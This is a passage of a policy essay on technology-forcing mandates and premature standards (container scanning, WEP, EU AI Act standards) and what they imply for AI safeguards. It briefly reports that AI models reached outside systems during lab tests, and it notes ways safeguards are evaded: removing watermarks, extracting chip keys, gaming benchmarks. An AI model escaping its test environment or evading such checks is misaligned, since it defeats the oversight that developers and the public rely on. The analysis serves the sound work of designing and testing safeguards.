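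Unlike the battery and the fuel, the scanning machines already existed. They took three to five minutes per container, according to *Supply Chain Security* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. At four minutes each, the 12 million containers that reach American ports in a year would take 800,000 hours to scan, which about 90 machines could do by running day and night.

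The pilot nevertheless failed at the ports that mattered most. Three small ports in Pakistan, Honduras and Britain scanned 54% to 86% of their US-bound cargo. Two larger ports never sustained more than 5%, and no port reached 100%. Containers that arrive on one ship and leave on another never pass through a gate where they could be scanned, and these made up about half of Hong Kong's US-bound cargo and 87% of Singapore's. Hong Kong scanned at one of its nine terminals for 16 months and stopped. Singapore withdrew before starting. Equipment broke down, and some images were too poor to use. The law did not specify who should pay, and American customs officers had no power over foreign ports.

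The department granted the first extension in May 2012, citing harm to trade and a lack of port space, as FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans* reported. It extended the date again in 2014, when its secretary called full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive", and again in 2016. That year the Congressional Budget Office estimated in *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* that full compliance would cost $12 billion to $32 billion over ten years. FreightWaves also reported a lawmaker's complaint that companies would not invest in better scanners while the department kept disparaging the mandate. The EPA faced the same credibility problem in the 1970s.

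The requirement remains in the statute, but officials have long followed a different plan. By 2022 all but one of the pilot ports had gone back to checking only suspicious containers, according to GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2022). GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) describes the same approach at 61 foreign ports. Nearly every container also passes through a radiation detector before it leaves an American port, but this protects less because a bomb would already have arrived.

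The department may have had good reason to stop trying. GAO cites estimates that an attack on a port with a weapon of mass destruction would cost between $58 billion and $1 trillion. If an attack would cost $1 trillion, scanning pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.12 to 0.32 percentage points, depending on which end of the CBO's cost range is right. If it would cost $58 billion, scanning would have to lower the chance by 2 to 5.5 points. Customs officials thought the chance was already low. GAO faulted them for never having done a proper cost-benefit analysis, so it is hard to tell whether the mandate was infeasible or just not worth the cost.

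A 2001 law gives some idea of what the machines could do under other conditions. It required the new Transportation Security Administration to screen every checked bag at American airports for explosives by the end of 2002, and the agency met the deadline at most airports. The agency had its own staff, a large budget and authority over the airports.

### What separates the cases

| | Car limits of 1970 | Electric cars | Cellulosic fuel | Container scanning |
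|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Grams per mile | Share of sales | Gallons | Share of containers scanned, but not of weapons caught |
| Who had to comply, and could they build it? | Carmakers, with catalyst firms | Carmakers, who depended on better batteries | Refiners, who could not | Shippers and foreign ports, who did not build scanners |
| Suppliers who stood to gain | Catalyst makers | Tesla, once it could sell credits | Fuel start-ups | Scanner makers |
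| Fallback technology | Engine changes that met the looser interim limits | Hybrids and cleaner petrol cars | Sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel | Radiation checks after arrival |
| Opponent | None outside the industry | None outside the industry | None outside the industry | Smugglers |
| Penalty | A ban on car sales | $5,000 for each missing car | Credits at under a dollar a gallon | Refusal of entry to unscanned cargo |

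Every rule had a measurable target, so that does not explain the difference in outcomes. Suppliers' potential gains do not explain it either. Fuel start-ups had as much to gain as catalyst makers, and investors backed them, but the fuel remained too expensive to make.

The evidence on penalties is also less clear than the theory suggests. Nobody expected the government to ban Ford's cars or turn away every unscanned ship, yet only the scanners failed to appear, while the catalytic converter was developed. California's $5,000 fine was much more believable, but the board rewrote the rule before carmakers had to pay it on any significant scale. Refiners did pay for their credits, but the payments had no effect. A believable penalty seems to help only when whoever faces it can respond by building the technology.

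A fallback technology reduces the harm when a mandate fails to produce the technology it calls for, but it also makes that failure more likely. When the EPA cut the 2012 cellulosic requirement, it kept the overall target for advanced fuels, reasoning that imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel could make up the missing 490 million gallons. The court accepted this. Fuel emissions still fell, but refiners could comply without advancing cellulosic technology. Hybrids gave carmakers in California a similar alternative, and were a real improvement themselves.

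The cases differ most clearly in how much work was left. Carmakers in 1972 mainly had to make converters last. Batteries still had to become several times cheaper, and no cellulosic plant had run commercially. The scanners worked, but the remaining difficulties were in ports that Congress did not govern. The D.C. Circuit's test requires an agency to name the remaining steps and say why the industry can complete them. Applying it would have revealed most of these differences in advance. It would have been harder to apply to batteries, because the plausible forecast of steady improvement available in 1990 proved about 20 years too optimistic.

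Four cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions, and a reader who prefers another explanation can probably find one that fits. The table also provides almost no evidence on whether a mandate can produce a safeguard that withstands deliberate evasion. Smugglers are the only opponents in it who would adapt to the technology, and the scanning mandate collapsed before they had to.

### Predicted and actual costs

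Defenders of forcing often argue that regulation costs less than predicted because companies under pressure find unexpected solutions. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared official forecasts with later findings for 28 rules. The forecasts overestimated total cost for 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

Much of that gap had nothing to do with invention. For environmental and workplace safety rules, forecasts of the cost per unit, such as each ton of pollution removed, were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs came in under the forecast partly because companies complied less fully than officials had expected, or because there was less pollution to remove. A rule can cost half as much as predicted because it removes half as much pollution. The exception was rules that used economic incentives such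 as tradable permits. Their unit costs were consistently lower than forecast, and unforeseen innovation seems to have been an important reason, which is consistent with the case of Tesla's credits.

Later studies checked forecasts of the ratio of benefits to costs. The White House's Office of Management and Budget, in *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), found that the forecast ratio was about right for 11 of 47 rules, too favourable for 22 and too unfavourable for 14. Harrington (2006), in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation*, examined 61 rules and found the ratio about right for 16, too favourable for 24 and too unfavourable for 21, which shows little bias.

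All of these studies compare forecast costs with actual costs, so they leave out any rule that officials waived before companies complied. The scanning law could not appear in them, however badly its drafters had misjudged it. The studies are useful evidence that companies exaggerate when they call a feasible rule ruinous, but they provide little evidence about rules whose technology may never arrive.

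### Why the record is hard to read

People remember successful mandates better than failed ones. The catalytic converter and the Montreal Protocol's replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals appear in most discussions, but few people outside the freight business have heard of the scanning law. Suppose that governments passed 100 technology-forcing mandates and 20 worked. If writers discuss eight of the successes and two of the failures, a reader will conclude that mandates work four times in five instead of one in five. Nobody has compiled the full list, so the real rate is unknown.

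Judgments of a mandate also depend on when they are made. A reviewer of the electric-car rule in 1996 would have found a weakened mandate, and one in 2003 would have found a failure. PPIC was right in 2007 about the technology of the time. By 2023, when a quarter of California's buyers were choosing plug-in cars, the same rule looked farsighted. The argument may change again, because Congress voted in 2025 to cancel the federal permission for a successor rule that would end most sales of new petrol cars by 2035, and California sued. Someone who waits long enough can call almost any mandate a success if the technology arrives for other reasons.

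No one can observe what would have happened without California's zero-emission vehicle mandate. Other states are a poor comparison because carmakers design cars for the whole country and Tesla could spend its income from selling credits anywhere. The lithium-ion cell would have existed without the mandate, but Tesla might not have survived to put it in cars.

### What carries over to AI safeguards

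Location checks on chips most resemble the catalytic converter. Prototypes exist, a few companies design nearly all the advanced chips, and a regulator can state the target as a distance in kilometres. The government can also refuse an export licence, a penalty it already applies. A mandate on Nvidia could therefore plausibly turn a prototype into a product. It is less certain to produce checks that withstand smugglers who extract a chip's key.

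Verifying how much computing other countries use is closer to container scanning. An American law can require a meter in a chip, but it cannot make a foreign data centre admit inspectors, just as customs officers could not make Singapore install scanners. A deadline in domestic law would probably be extended repeatedly, so governments would need to reach an agreement first.

With watermarks, the companies under the duty have the necessary skill. The EU's maximum fine for breaking its marking rule, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, is large enough to matter to them but not too large for regulators to impose. But the duty sets no required detection rate, whereas the car limits specified grams per mile, and this may be why it has not visibly improved the technology. A mandate to defeat capable attackers should also fail the D.C. Circuit's test, because it faces a theoretical objection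 in the proof that such attackers can remove any strong watermark, although that proof depends on its assumptions. There is no comparable objection to requiring a mark that survives light editing by a student.

Methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models have improved quickly without a legal requirement, so it would be hard to tell what a mandate had added. A mandate might lead to funding for the comparison models that reliable tests need, but it could not stop someone from giving a filtered model the passages left out of its training data.

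Historians could gather better evidence by listing every rule of the past 60 years that required technology not yet on sale, including those officials waived, and grading each one at its deadline and again 10 and 20 years later. They would need to choose those dates before looking at the results. Economists could also compare research spending before and after each announcement, at companies the rule covered and at similar companies it did not.

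For AI, a testing body could run the same attacks every year on safeguards that the law requires and on safeguards that it does not. If OpenAI's watermark detector, for example, gets better at recognising edited text much faster than comparable voluntary safeguards improve, the EU duty probably contributed. The comparison has to start soon, because there will be fewer unregulated safeguards and companies to compare with as more governments adopt similar duties.

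## What does a standard set too early cost?

A standard set before anyone knows which approach works can fail even when every company complies. Factories make the approved device and inspectors pass it, but the money goes into a method that turns out to be weak or soon obsolete. When a mandate is too strict, officials can see the problem in poor compliance. Ports missed the deadline in the container-scanning law, for example, and officials granted extensions, so anyone could see that Congress had asked for too much. Officials get no such warning when companies comply with a bad standard, and by the time someone finds the flaw, people have reasons to keep the method anyway.

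### Why people stay with a worse method

Economists use the term lock-in when a standard persists because people have already adapted to it. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David used the idea to explain why typists still use a keyboard layout from the 1870s. Typists learned the layout that offices already had, and offices kept buying it because typists knew it. David thought a rival layout, which August Dvorak patented in 1936, was faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for this was poor and came partly from Navy tests that Dvorak was connected to. They may be right about keyboards, but the case for lock-in does not depend on that example.

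Suppose ten firms exchange data by an old method. Each firm gains 1 for every partner it can reach, so each now gets 9. A new method would be worth 2 per partner, and switching costs 4. If all ten switch, each gets 18 − 4 = 14. A firm that switches alone reaches nobody and gets −4. If *k* of the other nine switch, a firm that joins them gets 2*k* − 4 and a firm that stays gets 9 − *k*. So although all ten would gain by switching together, each does better to keep the old method unless at least five others switch.

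Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that firms that benefit from using the same method will switch to a new one if they all know that they would all gain, because the first can count on the rest to follow. If each is unsure what the others want, they may all stay with the old method. A regulator or trade body can then help by announcing a common method and date. But if it does so before anyone has compared the methods, it may lead them all to adopt a bad one.

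Lock-in can also become permanent. If the firms have built the old method into so much equipment that switching costs 10 instead of 4, each firm would end up with 8 after a complete switch, less than the 9 it has now. Staying is then the right decision, although the firms would have done better to start with the new method. Laws add to the switching cost, and Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory regimes are stickier than people expect.

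### What it costs to have no standard

When much of Baltimore burned in February 1904, fire crews came from other cities, and many found that their hoses did not fit the local hydrants. Almost any common size would have worked, so even a poorly chosen standard would have done less damage than having none.

Declining to set a standard can also make a technology fail. In 1982 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let the market choose among several incompatible systems for AM stereo radio. Stations and radio makers hesitated, and by the time the FCC chose a system in 1993, as Congress had required, most listeners had lost interest.

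A hospital that buys software "with appropriate security" will struggle to prove that the seller broke the contract, and a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care has little to compare its conduct with.

### Television, Wi-Fi and recorded music

In 1986 the European Commission proposed HD-MAC, an analogue format for high-definition television, partly to stop a Japanese system from becoming the world standard. HD-MAC worked, and broadcasters used it to transmit the 1992 Olympics. But in 1990 the American company General Instrument had proposed an all-digital system that would fit into an ordinary television channel, something most engineers had thought was years away. European governments still adopted a directive in May 1992 making HD-MAC the standard for high-definition satellite broadcasts that were not fully digital. They abandoned the policy the next year.

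A related European rule, which required high-powered broadcasting satellites to use the same family of formats, had already hurt one company. British Satellite Broadcasting complied, lost time to problems with the new receiver chips, and launched in 1990. Its rival Sky had launched more than a year earlier, using the old format on a lower-powered satellite not covered by the rule. The two merged in November 1990, and the merged company kept Sky's equipment. Some Scandinavian channels used one of the European formats until 2006.

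In 1987 the FCC also began with mainly analogue proposals, but it tested the candidates before choosing. Competitors could therefore change their entries when digital transmission became practical, and the FCC adopted a digital standard in December 1996. Because the FCC waited, American viewers had no regular high-definition service until 1998.

Wi-Fi's first encryption method, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), was weak, whereas HD-MAC was a sound method that a better one overtook. The engineers' association IEEE included WEP in the original wireless standard of 1997. In 2001 cryptographers published a way to recover its keys, and free software that did so appeared within weeks. By then manufacturers had sold millions of devices, many of which could not run stronger encryption. The industry issued a stopgap for old hardware in 2003 and a full replacement in 2004, but many shops kept using WEP.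 From 2005 thieves stole more than 45 million card numbers from the American retailer TJX, reportedly after entering through a store's WEP network. The payment card industry did not ban WEP completely until June 2010.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 shows that a flexible standard can fail too. Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to include a control that blocked copies of copies and to pay a royalty on each machine. Makers could use an equivalent control or ask the Commerce Department to approve another. This flexibility did not help, because Congress had defined the product too narrowly, and personal computers soon made that definition outdated. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Rio, an early MP3 player, fell outside the Act because it copied music from a computer's hard drive, and a computer was not an audio recorder. Makers of digital tape recorders therefore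 bore costs that computer makers did not.

Record companies lost less when their watermarks failed, because the watermarks were not yet in players and nobody had to replace a player. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and electronics companies, offered the public prizes of up to $10,000 for defeating its candidate technologies. Within weeks, a team led by Edward Felten of Princeton University reported that it had defeated all four watermarks. The organisers disputed this, and the industry threatened legal action over the team's paper, which appeared in August 2001.

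### When a certificate does harm

TJX's loss is an example of false assurance. A retailer that believes its wireless encryption works may send card numbers over a network it would not use for them if it knew strangers could get in.

Suppose a company would trust an AI agent with 10 sensitive tasks if its safeguard were uncertified and 100 if it were certified. Each task has a 2% chance of a serious failure without a working safeguard and a 0.1% chance with one.

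| | Tasks | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate, no working safeguard | 10 | 0.2 |
| Certificate for a safeguard that works | 100 | 0.1 |
| Certificate for a safeguard that does not work | 100 | 2 |

Judged by failures alone, certification helps only if the certificate is more than about 95% likely to be right. The value of the 90 extra tasks lowers that threshold. But a safeguard with even odds of working may be well worth installing and still not worth certifying, because a certificate also changes how much risk people take.

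### Europe's late standards

A European standard can have legal force. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, among other things, but leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards from two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a listed standard are then presumed to comply. A regulator can still rebut the presumption, but a weak standard would mislead a company's customers and also give the company a defence.

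The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. They were due in April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. The Commission later moved the date to August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were to begin. The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the need for a very large committee to agree, and requirements that existing international work did not cover.

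CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional plan to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a public consultation open to all stakeholders went well, the bodies would skip the final vote and deal with comments in the next version. But companies will build their procedures around the first version, including any mistakes that commenters have already pointed out.

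A standard on quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work, took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was ten weeks after the duties were originally due to start. By then, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed them.

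| High-risk systems | Examples | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | Software for hiring, credit scoring or marking exams | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products (Annex I) | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators reasoned that applying the rules before standards and national authorities were in place could greatly increase costs. The European Commission had argued in its proposal that this could also slow innovation. Companies that guessed what the standards would require might have to redo the work, which small firms can least afford.

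Opponents of the delay answer that harmonised standards are voluntary and that companies have known the Act's requirements since 2024. In January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities expressed concern about how the delay would affect people's rights. The regulation's grace period also lets companies keep selling a system first sold before the start date without meeting the new duties, as long as its design stays the same. The delay therefore gives companies 16 more months to release hiring and credit software that qualifies for this exemption. That is hard to reconcile with the legislators' aim of simplifying "without reducing the level of protection".

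According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission first proposed that the duties begin six months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or 12 months for products, with the dates in the table as outer limits. Legislators made the outer limits the starting dates. The Commission's proposal could have started the duties sooner, but it would have given committee members who work for regulated companies a reason to draft slowly. With fixed dates, slow drafting doesn't help them unless legislators postpone the duties again. A better compromise would have been to start the duties that need no technical standard, such as keeping records, on the original date.

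### Minimum standards for American laboratories

The United States has chosen to move quickly. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests. President Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

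On 3 December each company agreed to form its team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for the controls by the end of the month. The companies are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

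Lock-in is not yet the main danger here, because each company can write its own standards. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that this lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This could create false assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who may audit or what independence means, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Customers might also mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is sound.

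Early, varied standards could still be useful if the companies published them, because outsiders could then compare six approaches before anyone chose one. The risk of lock-in will increase if Congress acts, because the accord mentions that its measures may eventually become law, and lawmakers in a hurry tend to copy existing standards.

An industry body might decide first. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Such a body could revise tests faster than Congress could, but the largest companies might write the tests that their smaller competitors must pass.

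### Whether benchmark results can carry legal weight

A standard for AI systems needs a test whose results hold outside the laboratory. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, cannot yet provide one. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometres an hour should also protect them at 40, because physics connects speed to force. Doctors can apply the results of a drug trial to new patients because they have theories about how traits such as weight affect the dose. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a large AI model gives the answers it does.

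Their example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In the test, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help", and no safe request does. A model that has learned only to refuse requests containing "help" gets a perfect score, but it will still tell a child how to build a bomb if the child asks without using that word. Real benchmarks have similar flaws. For example, a model can often get WMDP biology questions right just by choosing the longest answer.

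Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no benchmark of any size can indicate future behaviour. A sample can do so without a causal theory as long as it resembles later use. If testers draw 3,000 requests at random from children's actual requests, and the toy handles all of them safely, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 requests. At a million requests a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The figure also doesn't apply to people who look for failures, since they don't choose their requests at random.

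A regulator could give legal weight to a test of ordinary use if someone other than the developer draws a fresh sample each time. A pass on a fixed benchmark should not count as proof that a model withstands deliberate misuse. For high-risk uses, Stanovsky and colleagues would require a person to approve what the model does. For other uses, they would have companies define the possible failures and warn users that nobody can fully prevent them. Human approval is a reasonable stopgap where decisions are few and slow, but a person who must approve thousands a day will soon approve them without reading them.

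### Ways to limit the damage

Each of the usual remedies for a premature standard deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | Commitment to one method | Whether anyone can measure the result |
| Several approved methods | Dependence on a single method | Whether the rule covers the right products, as with the audio Act |
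| Numbered versions that expire | Endless use of an old method | What to do with hardware that cannot change, as with WEP |
| Public attack tests before adoption | Adoption of a method with easily found flaws | Attacks that nobody has thought of yet |

Public attack tests have the best record for safeguards that opponents will try to defeat. In 1997, the year WEP was introduced, the American standards agency NIST invited cryptographers around the world to propose a new encryption standard and attack one another's entries. It chose a Belgian design in 2000 and issued it the next year as the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the full replacement for WEP uses. NIST later held a similar contest for methods that could resist quantum computers. One candidate, SIKE, had been under scrutiny for more than four years when two researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core.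 NIST had not yet adopted SIKE. The agency also chose methods that rest on different mathematical problems, so that one discovery would be less likely to defeat them all.

Those contests took four years or more, which is a long time in AI. Published attacks on a model's weapons knowledge could also teach people to misuse it. Vetted testers could carry out such attacks in private and publish only the success rates. The law would also need to protect testers from the kind of threat Felten's team received.

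Even a well-tested standard needs a replacement plan, because new discoveries can weaken it. At the December meeting with the six companies, the White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". For AI safeguards, regulators could make each certificate expire after a year unless the product withstands that year's attacks. They should also keep fixed numbers out of statutes where they can, because such numbers go out of date quickly, as compute thresholds have. The EU's code of practice for marking AI content, which postponed one requirement to 2027, is easier to revise than the AI Act.

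### Signs that a field is ready

A field is probably ready for a standard when two competent laboratories can test the same safeguard and get the same result, and that result predicts how the safeguard performs in ordinary use. Text watermarking is not ready yet, because nobody outside the companies that deploy it can run such tests on their systems.

Before a standard prescribes a method, the best method should also stay the best for longer than the standard takes to write. The EU's quality-management standard took nearly three and a half years from request to legal effect. Claims about removing knowledge from AI models have lasted seven to ten months, so a standard that prescribed a method would probably be out of date before anyone adopted it. Another good sign is that new attacks become rarer or require more resources even though skilled people keep trying.

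Location checks on chips come closest to allowing a standard that limits error without prescribing a method, at least against opponents who cannot extract a chip's key. Laboratories can compare a chip's reported position with its real one, so regulators could set a maximum error and leave the method open.

A testing standard can come years before a product standard. Regulators could already require every company that marks text to report its results under a common test protocol, as Nemecek and colleagues propose, without demanding any particular score or watermark. If the test passages were badly chosen, regulators could replace them the next year, and no company would have to rebuild its product.
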